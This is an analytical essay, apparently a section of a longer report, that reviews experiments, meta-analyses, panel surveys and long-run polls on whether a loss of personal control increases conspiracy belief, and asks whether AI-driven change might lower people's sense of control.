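The best-designed replication was about religion. In 2008 the psychologist Aaron Kay and several colleagues published an experiment that became a standard demonstration of compensatory control. They asked people to write about a positive event from the past few months over which they had either total control or none. The events had to be positive so that bad moods could not explain the result. Participants then rated how likely it was that God, or some other nonhuman entity, controls events in the universe. Those who had recalled a lack of control believed more strongly in a controlling God. The exercise made no difference when the questions described God as a creator instead.

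The original experiment had only nine people per group. By September 2018, other works had cited the paper reporting it 602 times, according to *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2019).

Before running their own replication, Hoogeveen and colleagues pooled the original study with the existing replications, which had all been parts of larger projects. The average effect was 0.60, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.96, and the analysis gave strong evidence of a real effect. A reader in 2017 would have had good reason to believe in the effect, although most of the studies had fewer than 50 participants and the strongest evidence came from a conference poster.

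The new study was a registered replication, so reviewers approved the hypotheses and the planned analysis before anyone collected data. Kay was one of its authors, which makes it hard to argue that the team misunderstood the original. The 438 Dutch and 391 American participants all did the original exercise and answered the original two questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

In the Netherlands, belief in a controlling God averaged 2.55 among people who had recalled a lack of control and 2.76 among those who had recalled having it, the opposite of what the theory predicts (d ≈ −0.11). In the United States, the averages were 3.37 and 3.20, a small difference in the predicted direction (d ≈ 0.07). After adjusting for how religious people were, the data were 5.4 times as likely under "no effect" as under the theory in the Dutch sample and 11.2 times as likely in the American one. The researchers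 had expected a stronger effect in the United States, where religion is a more acceptable source of comfort, but they found no sign of that.

The questions seem to have measured belief as intended, since religious people scored far higher than others and women scored higher than men, as they usually do in such surveys. In the American sample, people who generally felt less in control of their lives also believed somewhat more in a controlling God, and van Elk and Lodder had found similar links in four of their seven experiments. So some differences between people fitted the theory, but the attempts to change how people felt did not change their beliefs.

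### What the pooled evidence adds up to

The strongest argument for the theory used to be a pooled estimate from the 2015 paper *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world*. Across 55 studies, Landau, Kay and Whitson found an average correlation of about 0.25 between lowered control and the search for structure (0.24 in Hoogeveen and colleagues' account), and saw no sign of publication bias.

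A funnel plot can reveal publication bias by plotting each study's result against its precision. Results from small, imprecise studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average, and those from large studies should cluster near it. If small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, one side of the funnel is empty. Van Elk and Lodder redid the analysis and concluded that the 2015 paper had overestimated the studies' margins of error, possibly because of a coding mistake, and that this made the empty side harder to see. With the corrected margins, the average correlation was 0.26, and adjusting for the missing studies reduced it to 0.186, or a d of 0.38.

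The corrected effect of 0.38 is still respectable. A random person from the low-control group would score higher than a random person from the other group about 61% of the time. But the correction accounts only for missing studies, not for the inflation that occurs when researchers try several analyses and report the one that worked. Like the original average, 0.38 also covers much more than conspiracy belief.

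Even so, suppose the true difference is 0.38 standard deviations and an experiment has 12 people in each group, as did the 2008 experiment that asked about conspiracies and threatening events. The difference between the two group averages has a standard error of √(2/12), or 0.41 standard deviations. To be significant, the difference has to be about 2.07 times as large as that, which is 0.85. This is more than twice the true difference, so only roughly 15% of such experiments would find a significant effect, and the rest would fail even though the theory was true.

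The successful studies would show an effect more than twice as large as the real one. To have an 80% chance of success, researchers would need about 110 people in each group.

The same arithmetic makes the 2008 paper look odd. Five of its six experiments reached p = 0.05 or lower on their main measure. If the true effect was 0.38 each time, each of the five had about a 15% to 24% chance of doing so, and the chance that all five would was around one in 3,000. So either the effect in those experiments was much larger than 0.38, or other experiments or analyses did not work out and were never published. The larger studies since then make the first explanation hard to believe.

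The most relevant estimate for conspiracy belief comes from *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?* (Stojanov and Halberstadt, 2020), which combined 45 effect sizes from 23 published and unpublished studies, including six of Stojanov's own. The average effect of lack of control on conspiracy belief was d = −0.05, which was not significant. According to a news summary, *Study suggests conspiracy theory beliefs are not used to compensate* (Rigg, 2021), 78% of the studies used a recall exercise and the average sample was 375 people.

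The minus sign has different meanings in different papers. In Stojanov and colleagues' pooled result for their six studies, a negative number meant that people with lowered control were less conspiratorial. A later review, *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, uses the opposite convention, so its −0.13 and −0.15 for two low-control exercises mean that conspiracy belief rose slightly. The −0.05 probably follows the first convention, since it comes from the same researchers in the same year. If so, the effect goes slightly against the theory. Otherwise, it is in the predicted direction but tiny, since a d of 0.05 would raise the share of people above the threshold in the earlier example from 20% to 21%.

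It made no difference whether a study compared low control with a neutral condition or with high control, which exercise it used, whether it checked that the exercise had worked, or whether the participants were students or online workers. Only the type of question mattered, with studies more likely to find the predicted effect when they asked about specific conspiracy theories than when they used general statements. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, a study of New Zealanders over three years, summarises this as a small effect on specific beliefs and none on general ones.

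Specific theories may be an exception because they are easier to shift. Someone can change their mind about whether one election was rigged without changing their whole outlook. But the small early studies with positive results also used specific situations, such as a missed promotion, a tampered voting machine or a bribed council, so publication bias in those studies could produce the same pattern. The larger studies of specific theories (Stojanov and colleagues' fourth and fifth, and Nyhan and Zeitzoff's) found no effect. A small effect on specific theories is possible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first looks.

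### Did the exercises fail, or the theory?

Defenders of the theory can reasonably answer some of this by arguing that a few minutes of writing may not make people feel helpless. If so, the failed replications show that the exercise doesn't work, and they don't count against the theory.

Bukowski and colleagues examined what people write when they do these exercises. They first took 627 descriptions by students who had followed the 2008 method and recalled an event of any kind in which they had or lacked control. They had to remove the words "any" and "complete" from the instructions, because many people in an earlier study had objected that nobody ever has complete control or none at all. Among those who wrote about lacking control, 34% described trying to do something about it, and 21% of their stories ended happily. Stories about having control were almost all active and cheerful. So the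 two groups differed in mood and in memories of success or failure as well as in control.

A second set of 454 descriptions included some collected with the method from the religion experiment, which requires a positive event. These stories were mostly about luck. Hoogeveen and colleagues give similar examples from their study, including one from someone whose neighbour had quietly paid for dinner. Events like this seem unlikely to make people feel the need for a controlling God. In the same study, 70 of the 829 participants could not think of a suitable event.

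Bukowski and colleagues then compared the methods directly in a preregistered experiment with 506 Polish adults. One group recalled any event, another a positive event and a third a negative event, in each case with or without control, while a baseline group described walking a familiar route. In all three recall groups, the exercise without control made people remember having less control over the event, but it lowered their sense of control over their lives in general only when they recalled any event or a negative one.

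This distinction matters because many studies only ask whether the remembered event was uncontrollable. People can remember having no control over a delayed flight last year without feeling any less in control today. In Hoogeveen and colleagues' Dutch sample, participants who recalled an event they couldn't control rated their control over it at 2.85 out of 7, compared with 5.62 for those who recalled one they could control. But the groups hardly differed in how much control they felt over their lives (d = 0.01 in the Netherlands and 0.08 in the United States).

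The defence therefore works fairly well for the study of belief in God, which did not lower participants' general sense of control and so could not test what happens when it falls. However, the original experiment used the same exercise, so if the exercise does not make people feel less in control, the 2008 result was not evidence for the theory either. Kay and colleagues had checked their exercise in a separate pilot study because they thought believing in God would restore people's sense of control before anyone could measure a drop. But belief in God did not rise in the replication, so it could not have restored participants' sense of control, and a drop should still have been visible.

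The defence works much less well for conspiracy belief. Stojanov and colleagues' first study used the version that does lower general control, confirmed that it had done so, and still found no increase in conspiracy thinking. That version also worsens people's mood, which Bukowski and colleagues regard as a flaw, but a bad mood should, if anything, make people more suspicious and a positive result more likely. However, only two of the six studies included the check on control, and it clearly succeeded in only one, so the defence is not ruled out.

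Bukowski and colleagues suggest that different exercises may affect different kinds of control. Recalling lucky events may remind people that the world is random and lead them to look for order, such as in a controlling God or a benevolent government. Recalling failures may make people feel incompetent and lead them to blame others or look for conspiracies. This idea is sensible, but existing studies partly test it, and their results count against it. Hoogeveen and colleagues tested the effect of lucky events on belief in a controlling God, and Stojanov and colleagues tested the effect of mostly unpleasant events on conspiracy belief. Neither found an effect.

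Two small experiments in *Lacking Control* give some support to the idea that it matters whether the event was good or bad. People who lacked control in bad circumstances saw more patterns that were not there, while people who lacked control in good circumstances saw fewer images than people with full control. This could explain why the positive version of the exercise does so little. It can't explain the results for conspiracy belief, because those participants were free to describe bad events and generally would have done so.

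Culture is another possible explanation. In 2023, Gibbs and colleagues, including Kay, restated the theory, emphasizing cultural differences in how people respond to low control. But the null results come from the Netherlands, the Middle East and North Africa, and American and online samples, so it isn't clear in which culture the effect should appear.

Defenders of the effect have shown that many of the experiments were poor tests, but they have not produced a better experiment in which it reappears. Bukowski and colleagues say that weak exercises are only one reason for the failures, alongside publication bias and questionable research practices.

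### Lasting loss of control

The experiments provide the least evidence about the situation that matters most for the worry about AI, a lasting loss of control. Participants in Stojanov and colleagues' studies spent a few minutes remembering a past event, whereas someone whose occupation is disappearing may feel helpless every day for years. Stojanov and colleagues acknowledge that they could not study this, and think it possible that people who lack control for a long time do come to rely on conspiracy theories, even though a short reminder has no such effect.

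They also note that their participants might write about a cancelled holiday and then rate an unrelated theory about the New World Order. In real life, the theory often explains what went wrong, as when someone with a serious illness hears that a laboratory created the virus. Stojanov's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Conspiracy theory beliefs*, tentatively concludes that losing control encourages conspiracy thinking only in certain cases, for example when people face an extreme threat and know of a conspiracy theory that would explain it. Someone who feels vaguely uneasy about AI would not meet both conditions, but an illustrator who has lost most of her clients to image generators would if she then heard that technology companies had secretly agreed to ruin her profession.

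The null results do apply to milder cases. Reading an alarming article about AI, or worrying about it for an evening, is much like the laboratory exercise, which does not make people noticeably more conspiratorial. If news coverage of AI makes people more suspicious, it is probably because of what the coverage says about companies and governments, not because readers briefly feel helpless.

Nobody has properly tested the theory on lasting helplessness, but that doesn't mean it must be true there. Supporters originally presented the short exercises as strong evidence because such a small intervention appeared to change deep beliefs, which Kay and colleagues called "rather striking". Without those results, the claim about lasting loss of control is still plausible but has little experimental support. Researchers cannot ethically make people helpless for a year, so they have to study real events,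 such as disasters and political defeats. These take away far more control than a writing exercise does, but they also cause stress, uncertainty and threats to people's identity.

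## What surveys, disasters and long-run polls show

Making people feel helpless in an experiment did not make them more conspiratorial, but people who feel less in control of their lives do tend to believe more conspiracy theories. The correlation was −0.24 among the online workers in the first of the 2020 experiments. *Perceived Lack of Control and Conspiracy Theory Beliefs* (Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt, 2022) surveyed people in nine American states and found correlations of −0.21 for general conspiracy thinking and −0.15 for belief in specific theories.

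### How strong the link is

Biddlestone and colleagues combined 971 effect sizes from 279 studies with 137,406 participants. They sorted the motives behind conspiracy belief into three groups. The average correlation with conspiracy belief was 0.14 for the wish to know what is going on, 0.16 for the wish to feel safe, and 0.16 for the wish to think well of oneself and one's group.

The category for the wish to feel safe includes anxiety, stress and the feeling that the world is dangerous, as well as lack of control. For low personal control alone, the average correlation was only 0.06, and it fell to a non-significant 0.04 when the researchers estimated all the motives together. This link is much weaker than the online surveys suggest. The correlation also varied between studies by more than its average size, so the link may be sizeable in some populations and absent in others.

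Feeling little control over politics and society had a clearly stronger, medium-sized link with conspiracy belief. If the same holds for AI, feeling that you have no say in it would matter more than feeling that it has disrupted your own life.

The strongest correlations were with the beliefs that the world is dangerous and that society is breaking down. These correlations are less informative than they look because the two questionnaires partly measure the same opinion. Someone who thinks a secret group runs the country is unlikely to say that society is in good order.

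The link also depends on what people feel threatened by. Feeling threatened by events or other people had a correlation of 0.20 with conspiracy belief outside the COVID-19 pandemic, but only 0.02 in studies about the pandemic. Biddlestone and colleagues trace this to research in which people who found the virus threatening were no more likely, and often less likely, to call it a hoax or a man-made weapon. It makes sense that frightened people would reject a theory that there is nothing to fear. By the same reasoning, people frightened of AI would probably be drawn to theories about what AI companies are hiding rather than the theory that the danger is invented to sell products.

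Experimental effects were roughly half the size of the correlations, and very small for the wish to feel safe. Other explanations could account for much of the remaining correlation, though the experimental effects may also be smaller because a laboratory exercise is weaker than real life.

### Other ways to explain it

The most obvious possibility is that conspiracy belief makes people feel powerless. Someone who comes to believe that a hidden group decides elections, wars and recessions has good reason to think their own efforts count for little. Some questionnaires make this link almost true by definition. In the New Zealand survey reported in *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, one of the two questions about control asked whether other people have too much power over important parts of the respondent's life.

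Real disadvantage could also produce both a weak sense of control and suspicion of institutions. People with little money or insecure work have less control over their lives, and they may have had worse dealings with employers, officials and the police. Adamus, Šrol and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal analysis shows possible distinct patterns of associations*, point out that such people can have rational reasons to suspect institutions. If so, their suspicion comes from experience, and restoring their sense of control without changing how institutions treat them would do little to reduce it.

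Adamus and colleagues expected money worries to reduce trust in institutions, and low trust to increase conspiracy belief. To test this, they surveyed 925 Slovak adults in autumn 2021, summer 2022 and spring 2023 about their finances, their trust in institutions such as the health ministry, and their belief in 18 unfounded claims about COVID-19. Money worries did not predict lower trust later on, but low trust predicted later conspiracy belief, which predicted later money worries.

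That sequence would suggest reverse causation, but it was no longer significant when the researchers allowed for lasting differences between people. The first analysis could not distinguish people who became more suspicious and later started to worry about money from people who were always more suspicious and more worried than their neighbours. In the stricter analysis, between the first two surveys, people whose conspiracy belief was higher than usual for them later worried more about money, but between the second and third, the money worries came first.

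The lasting differences were large. People who generally distrusted institutions were much more likely to believe the claims about COVID-19 (trust and belief had a correlation of −0.79), while the correlation between money worries and belief was 0.24. Trust might therefore be more important to watch. But such a strong correlation between trust and belief also suggests that distrusting the health ministry and believing that it is lying about vaccines are nearly the same attitude, in which case saying that one causes the other doesn't mean much.

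### Following the same people

The New Zealand survey is the largest study to follow individuals over time. Its analysis of people's sense of control used answers from 50,339 adults between 2019 and 2022. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with a statement that official accounts of major world events often hide the truth. The researchers separated lasting differences between people from changes within each person. This let them test whether people who usually feel powerless are also usually suspicious, and separately whether someone who feels more powerless than usual one year is more suspicious than usual the next. The second test is much closer to what the worry about AI predicts.

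The lasting differences between people were clear, and of the four needs in the study, control had the strongest link with conspiracy belief. The changes within people were tiny. When someone's sense of control was one point lower than usual, their suspicion a year later was about 0.05 points higher. Even a serious drop on the control scale, from 5 to 3, has a predicted rise in suspicion of 0.1 points on a seven-point scale.

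The reverse effect was about the same size. When someone was one point more suspicious than usual, their sense of control a year later was about 0.04 points lower. So the study gives the theory and the rival explanation about equally weak support. It also counts against the idea that conspiracy theories console people. If they did, believers should have felt more in control afterwards.

In the same data, people who found their lives more meaningful than usual became slightly more conspiratorial a year later, by a standardised 0.02, compared with 0.04 for a loss of control. Nobody had predicted this increase, and people who usually find life meaningful are less conspiratorial than others. With 50,000 people, even a minor flaw in the questions or the model can produce a statistically significant result, which is another reason not to make much of effects this small.

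The study could also have missed suspicion that flared up after a setback and faded within months, because it asked people once a year. It overlapped with the pandemic, when a question about power over one's own life may have made people think of lockdowns.

Shorter studies have looked at distress, which is related to lack of control but different from it. *Do stress, depression and anxiety lead to beliefs in conspiracy theories* (Fox, 2025) surveyed 970 people in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom seven times at monthly intervals. The data supported one of 15 preregistered hypotheses, that people who were more anxious than usual would later believe more in conspiracy theories, and the effect was slight. If none of the 15 effects existed and each test had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one test would still come out positive about 54% of the time. Belief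 in conspiracy theories did not make people more distressed later.

Loneliness follows the same pattern. In *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?*, people who were generally lonelier held stronger conspiracy beliefs, but in a study with five rounds of questions, neither changes in loneliness nor changes in belief predicted later changes in the other.

These studies find so little partly because people's conspiracy beliefs don't change much over time. The New Zealand researchers cite an earlier study with seven monthly surveys, in which 91% of the variation in conspiracy belief was between people and 9% was within the same person over time.

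### A referendum and five hundred tornadoes

Ordinary years may simply not shake people enough. Stojanov and colleagues therefore looked at two events that plausibly took away people's control.

The first was political. Greece had objected for decades to its northern neighbour calling itself Macedonia, which is also the name of a Greek region, and had kept the country out of the European Union and NATO. In 2018 the two governments agreed on the name North Macedonia, and the Macedonian government held a referendum on it. Opponents organised a boycott to keep turnout below the required 50%. Turnout was 37%, and the opponents celebrated. But the government had declared the vote advisory, and the name changed in February 2019.

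A market research company questioned ethnic Macedonians about conspiracy thinking straight after the referendum and again a year later. Stojanov and colleagues analysed the answers of 61 opponents and 55 supporters of the new name. On a scale from 1 to 7, opponents' scores rose from 5.19 to 5.48, while supporters' scores showed no real change, going from 4.62 to 4.56.

This is probably the best evidence that a real loss makes people more conspiratorial, but it isn't very strong. The opponents' rise was significant by itself (p = 0.01), but the theory also requires that they changed more than the supporters did, and that difference was only borderline (p = 0.05, or 0.07 after adjusting for education and changes in emotion). The reported size of the opponents' rise, d = 0.66, comes from a conversion that suits two separate groups better than one group answering twice. The rise was a little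 under 0.3 when measured against the spread of scores between people. Nearly half of the original sample dropped out before the second survey.

The survey did not measure how much control people felt they had, so the mechanism is a guess. Some opponents may have become more suspicious because they felt helpless. Others may have drawn a fair conclusion about how their government works, since it went ahead with the name change even though the referendum fell short of its own turnout rule. Stojanov and colleagues add that theories about the name change could simply have spread among the opponents during the year.

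The second event was a series of over 500 tornadoes that hit the American Midwest in May 2019. On 1 June, the researchers surveyed 266 online workers in the affected states. They asked how badly the storms had hurt the workers or damaged their homes, how much control the workers felt, and whether they believed general conspiracy theories, specific ones unrelated to weather, and three claims about weather manipulation, such as that governments control the weather to benefit certain industries.

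Low perceived control had a correlation of −0.33 with the weather theories, significantly stronger than with the other two kinds. People more affected by the storms also believed the weather theories more, with a correlation of 0.52. So if real losses encourage conspiracy belief, they may mainly encourage theories about whatever caused the loss. A person who loses work to an AI system might come to suspect AI companies without becoming more suspicious of vaccines.

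But the published correlations imply that a lower sense of control accounts for only about 0.05 of the 0.52. The rest must come from something else. Perhaps people who believe that someone steers tornadoes toward them are inclined to report more harm from tornadoes.

The paper reports that tornado victims increased their belief in weather conspiracies, but the researchers had not surveyed them before the storms. They compared answers given after the storms with those from three months later, when 152 people responded again. By then, respondents felt slightly more in control, and their average belief in weather conspiracies had fallen from 2.06 to 1.96, a change that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). People who regained a greater sense of control did tend to give up more of their belief in weather conspiracies, as the theory predicts. Most respondents had barely felt the storms, though,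 and rated the effect on their lives at an average of 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 8.

### Polls of whole populations

Even a clear effect on disaster victims would not show that a whole society can become more conspiratorial. Most Americans think their society has. *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?* (Uscinski, Enders and colleagues, 2022) cites polls in which 73% said conspiracy theories were "out of control" and 59% said people were more likely to believe them than 25 years earlier.

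Uscinski and colleagues searched for old national polls about conspiracy theories, the earliest from 1966, and asked the questions again with the same wording. Across 46 conspiracy theories and related false claims, belief rose for 7, fell for 17 and did not change significantly for 22. The table shows some of these claims.

| Claim | Earlier poll | Later poll | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
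| Someone is hiding human contact with aliens | 23% (2019) | 33% (2020) | +10 |
| George Soros is plotting to control the world | 19% (2011) | 26% (2021) | +7 |
| More than one person was behind President Kennedy's murder | 50% (1966) | 56% (2021) | +6 |
| The government faked the Moon landings | 6% (1995) | 10% (2021) | +4 |
| US officials planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 | 19% (2011) | 19% (2021) | 0 |
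| Global warming is a hoax | 37% (2013) | 19% (2021) | −18 |
| A larger conspiracy killed Martin Luther King | 59% (1981) | 33% (2021) | −26 |
| Ronald Reagan's campaign had Iran delay the release of American hostages | 43% (1991) | 12% (2021) | −31 |

Two conspiracy theories about COVID-19 had gained no support among Americans by May 2021, though the pandemic should have favored such theories. People lost control over work, travel and family life, and hardly anybody understood the disease at first. The share who believed that powerful people had released the virus on purpose was 31% in March 2020 and 29% in May 2021. The share who believed the virus was a pretext for putting tracking devices in people's bodies fell from 18% in June 2020 to 12% in May 2021.

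Polls in Germany, Great Britain, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Sweden in 2016 and 2018 gave similar results. Of the 35 comparisons, 27 showed no significant change and 7 showed a fall. The only rise was in Holocaust denial in Sweden, from 1% to 3%.

Uscinski and colleagues also measured general conspiracy thinking in eight American surveys between 2012 and 2021. Respondents rated four statements from 1 to 5, such as that secret plots control much of our lives. The average rose by 0.17 between 2012 and 2016. In every later survey it was either no different from the 2012 level or below it.

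Between 2012 and 2020, Americans became more likely to suspect six of nine listed groups of plotting, including the two main political camps, the government and foreign countries, and less likely to suspect corporations, international organisations and labour unions. But the average number of groups that people suspected rose only slightly, from 2.56 to 2.70.

### Doubts about the flat line

The comparison of old and new polls may be biased towards finding a fall in belief, because pollsters tend to ask about a theory when it is in the news. They asked whether the police had framed O.J. Simpson in October 1995, the month his trial ended, and 34% said yes. By 2021 only 11% did, and many respondents would have been too young to remember the trial. Uscinski and colleagues' data fit this explanation, since the longer the gap between two polls, the more belief had dropped. The results for a theory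 that researchers made up, that energy-saving light bulbs make people obedient, also fit. That theory has never been in the news, and belief in it went from 11% to 12% in ten years.

New theories could be replacing old ones, and the method misses any theory too recent to have an earlier poll. For example, the list does not include the claim that Democrats stole the 2020 presidential election. Uscinski and colleagues anticipated the general objection and found that theories first polled more recently did not start out with more believers than older ones. This partly answers the objection, but pollsters used to ask only about a few famous theories and now ask about many obscure ones, which would lower the starting figures for recent theories.

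They also admit that conspiratorial people might have become less willing to answer polls. They reply that general conspiracy thinking was stable too, but that result also comes from polls.

These objections show that comparing individual theories could have missed a modest rise in belief, not that belief has risen. The eight surveys of general conspiracy thinking are better evidence because their questions do not go out of date, but they end in May 2021, before most people had used an AI chatbot.

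Newer figures are scarce. In *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence*, researchers asked Americans in 2022, 2023 and 2024 whether Satan-worshipping paedophiles control the government, the media and finance, the central claim of the QAnon movement. The share who agreed strongly or very strongly was 8.8%, 8.7% and 9.3%. The share who rejected the claim outright fell from 75.3% to 72.1%, while more people agreed "somewhat". Belief therefore rose slightly over two years in which AI chatbots spread rapidly, but 2024 was also an election year, and the survey provides no evidence linking the change to AI.

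Other recent surveys measure only how common conspiracy thinking is at one time. Perlis, Uslu and colleagues (2025), in *Conspiratorial thinking in a 50-state survey of American adults*, put Uscinski's four statements to 123,781 people and found that 78.6% agreed with at least one and 19.0% with all four. The first figure is less alarming than it sounds because one of the statements is that a few people will always run things even in a democracy, which many political scientists would probably accept. Change Research's *The New American Mythology*, a poll of 1,590 voters in August 2025, also describes conspiracy theories as widespread, but has no earlier poll for comparison.

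Gong, Phoenix and colleagues, in *Conspiracy thinking in American politics*, disagree with Uscinski. They think conditions favour a surge because misinformation is easier to find, trust in authorities has been declining steadily, and supporters of the two parties increasingly dislike each other. These are sensible reasons to expect a rise, but similar conditions existed between 2012 and 2021, when the surveys found no lasting increase.

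### How much a loss of control could matter

A rough calculation shows how much conspiracy belief would rise if the worry were correct. In the earlier example, 20% of people score above the threshold for belief. If the average sense of control fell by half a standard deviation, and the whole correlation of 0.24 between control and conspiracy belief were causal, the average belief score would rise by 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12 standard deviations, and the share of believers would go from 20% to about 23%.

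The result depends on which correlation one uses:

| Correlation with low control | Where it comes from | Believers after the fall in control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | Meta-analysis, personal control | 20.9% |
| 0.15 | Tornado survey, specific theories | 22.2% |
| 0.24 | Online workers, conspiracy mentality | 23.5% |
| 0.33 | Tornado survey, weather theories | 24.9% |

Each of these estimates is an upper limit for the correlation it uses, because some of each link surely comes from reverse causation, disadvantage or distrust. Half a standard deviation is also a very large change for a whole country. The writing exercise in the 2020 experiments produced slightly more than that, but only for a few minutes, and a national change would have to last. In the tornado survey, the average sense of control recovered by less than a fifth of a standard deviation over three months.

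Even a rise of three percentage points would mean about six million more believers in a country with 200 million adults, but it would be hard to see in polls. Belief that someone is hiding contact with aliens rose by 10 points in eight months without any obvious loss of control to explain it.

### Who is in the average

A loss of control caused by AI would affect some people more than others, which is the best reason not to be reassured by a flat average. In the Macedonian survey, for example, average conspiracy thinking among all 116 people went from 4.91 to 5.02, which was not significant (p = 0.20). It took a comparison of opponents and supporters to show that one side had become more suspicious.

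Election winners and losers regularly change places, so rises and falls in suspicion can cancel out. In March 2020, 27% of Americans believed that Republicans had stolen presidential elections. By May 2021, after a Democrat had taken office, the share had fallen to 15%. If belief in a Democratic plot rose among Republicans over the same period, a measure of general suspicion could have stayed the same even though millions of people had changed their minds.

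Losing a livelihood to AI may not be like losing an election, because an occupation that disappears will not return four years later. If 10% of adults lost their livelihood and their conspiracy thinking rose by half a standard deviation, while everybody else's stayed the same, the national average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations. *The sociodemographic correlates of conspiracism* uses nine American surveys of between 1,000 and 2,023 people, all with the same four statements. Even two surveys of 2,000 people each would usually miss this rise, because the difference between them would have to be about 0.06 to be significant. Within the affected group, however, the share believing a theory that 20% had believed before would rise to about 37%.

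What suspicious people are willing to do can also change while their number stays the same. Enders, Klofstad and Uscinski (2024) found that the correlation between conspiracy thinking and support for political violence tripled between 2012 and 2022. All three also worked on the study of long-run polls, so they are unlikely to exaggerate the growth of conspiracy theories. The correlation does not show that suspicion made anybody more violent, but conspiracy thinking predicted support for violence better in 2022 than in 2012.

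## Does AI-driven change lower people's sense of control?

The rough estimate that a loss of control might add a few percentage points to the share of believers assumed that the average person's sense of control had dropped by half a standard deviation. Very little research shows whether AI is causing any drop. When pollsters ask about AI, they usually ask whether people are worried, but someone can worry a great deal about what AI will do to the world in twenty years and still feel in charge of their own life.

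The most direct polling comes from Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), a survey of 5,023 adults. Only 13% thought they had a great deal or quite a bit of control over whether AI played a part in their lives, while 30% thought they had some and 57% thought they had little or none. The share who wanted more control over AI in their lives rose from 55% in 2024 to 61%.

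This looks like strong support for the first step of the worry, but control over AI is much narrower than control over one's life. Search engines put AI summaries above their results whether or not users ask for them, and 60% of American adults read them (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Someone could truthfully say they have no control over these summaries and not mind much. AI experts, who are presumably not helpless, also largely want more control over AI in their lives (Pew Research Center, *Artificial intelligence in daily life*, 2025).

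In *Suspicious of AI?*, Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the theory by asking 300 Americans whether AI made important areas of their lives, such as work and family, feel uncontrollable. The average answer was 1.99 on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). Answers to similar questions about feeling powerless because of AI averaged 1.98. So most of these people did not think AI had taken away much control over their lives, even though most Americans think they have little control over AI.

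The average was close to the bottom of the scale, but the standard deviation was 1.39, so a minority gave much higher answers. The study appeared in April 2025, so the answers are also old given how fast AI changes.

### Work and income

AI makes people uncertain about at least three things: their work and income, whether what they see is real, and where society is heading. It could most plausibly reduce personal control through work, since losing a job affects a person's income, daily routine and plans.

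Young Americans are increasingly concerned that AI will take jobs (Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). But many people who expect harm see it more as a predictable loss than as a matter of chance. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents expected a range of bad economic effects, such as lower wages and fewer jobs, 33.5% thought AI would complement workers' skills, and only 17% were highly uncertain. The pessimists favoured taxing and regulating AI and restricting immigration, which are ordinary political demands that don't require belief in a conspiracy.

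The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), an essay by a pollster, cites an August 2025 survey in which 57% of workers saw new technology as more of an opportunity than a threat. Workers without a college degree were only slightly less positive than graduates (55% versus 61%). However, young people in the pollster's focus groups feared that AI was shifting power from workers to employers. This fear is about control, but focus groups can't show how common it is.

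The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* provides the best evidence that expected job losses change political attitudes. Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs analysed a survey of over 37,000 people in 38 European countries. In most countries, the prevailing view was that AI destroys more jobs than it creates. People who held this view were less satisfied with democracy and less politically active.

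The researchers then ran experiments in Britain and the United States. Participants who read a scenario in which AI replaces workers trusted democratic institutions less than those who read one in which AI creates jobs, and were less willing to engage politically with AI. Since the experiments compared bad news with good news, the good news may have raised trust as much as the bad news lowered it.

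The study did not examine why trust differed. People may have felt that events were out of their hands, or blamed the government for failing to protect jobs. Lower trust could still matter for conspiracy belief, because the two were very closely related in the Slovak surveys.

### What is real

Uncertainty about what is real is more plausibly new, because realistic fakes used to be hard to make. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 76% of Americans said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether a person or an AI had made a picture, video or text. Only 12% were extremely or very confident that they could, and 53% had little or no confidence.

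These answers measure something like control, since people doubt that they can do a thing they want to do, but only control over one task. They don't show whether people who doubt they can spot fakes also feel less able to run their own lives.

Some AI-generated fakes encourage conspiracy theories. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) identifies 11 cases in which AI-generated content fed theories about the government intruding on people's privacy and freedoms, some with millions of views. But view counts do not show that anyone changed their mind. Even if people did, it may not have been because they felt helpless, since a convincing fake could also persuade someone who feels in control.

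Many chatbot users say they take precautions. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) surveyed 1,505 American adults in May 2026, including 1,163 chatbot users. Of the users, 66% said they checked a chatbot's accuracy against other sources, and 51% had given up on a particular chatbot because it performed badly. People probably overstate how carefully they check. Still, 22% said they had felt manipulated, which may be a sign of alertness as much as helplessness.

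### Where society is heading

In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Gottfried and colleagues found a similar 63% in February, while 2% said it was too slow. In the same survey, 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, but 31% expected it to be bad for them personally.

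It is less clear that people are growing more worried as AI advances. The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It was 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025, and 52% again in June 2026, according to SSRS's *Young adults concerned about AI*. AI systems improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, but the share barely changed. If rapid change steadily wore down people's confidence, we would expect the share to have kept rising.

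These answers are about worry. Confidence in institutions is closer to socio-political control, which is more strongly linked to conspiracy belief than personal control is. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. But someone can doubt the government's ability to regulate AI and still feel able to influence the government.

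### When people read about AI in government

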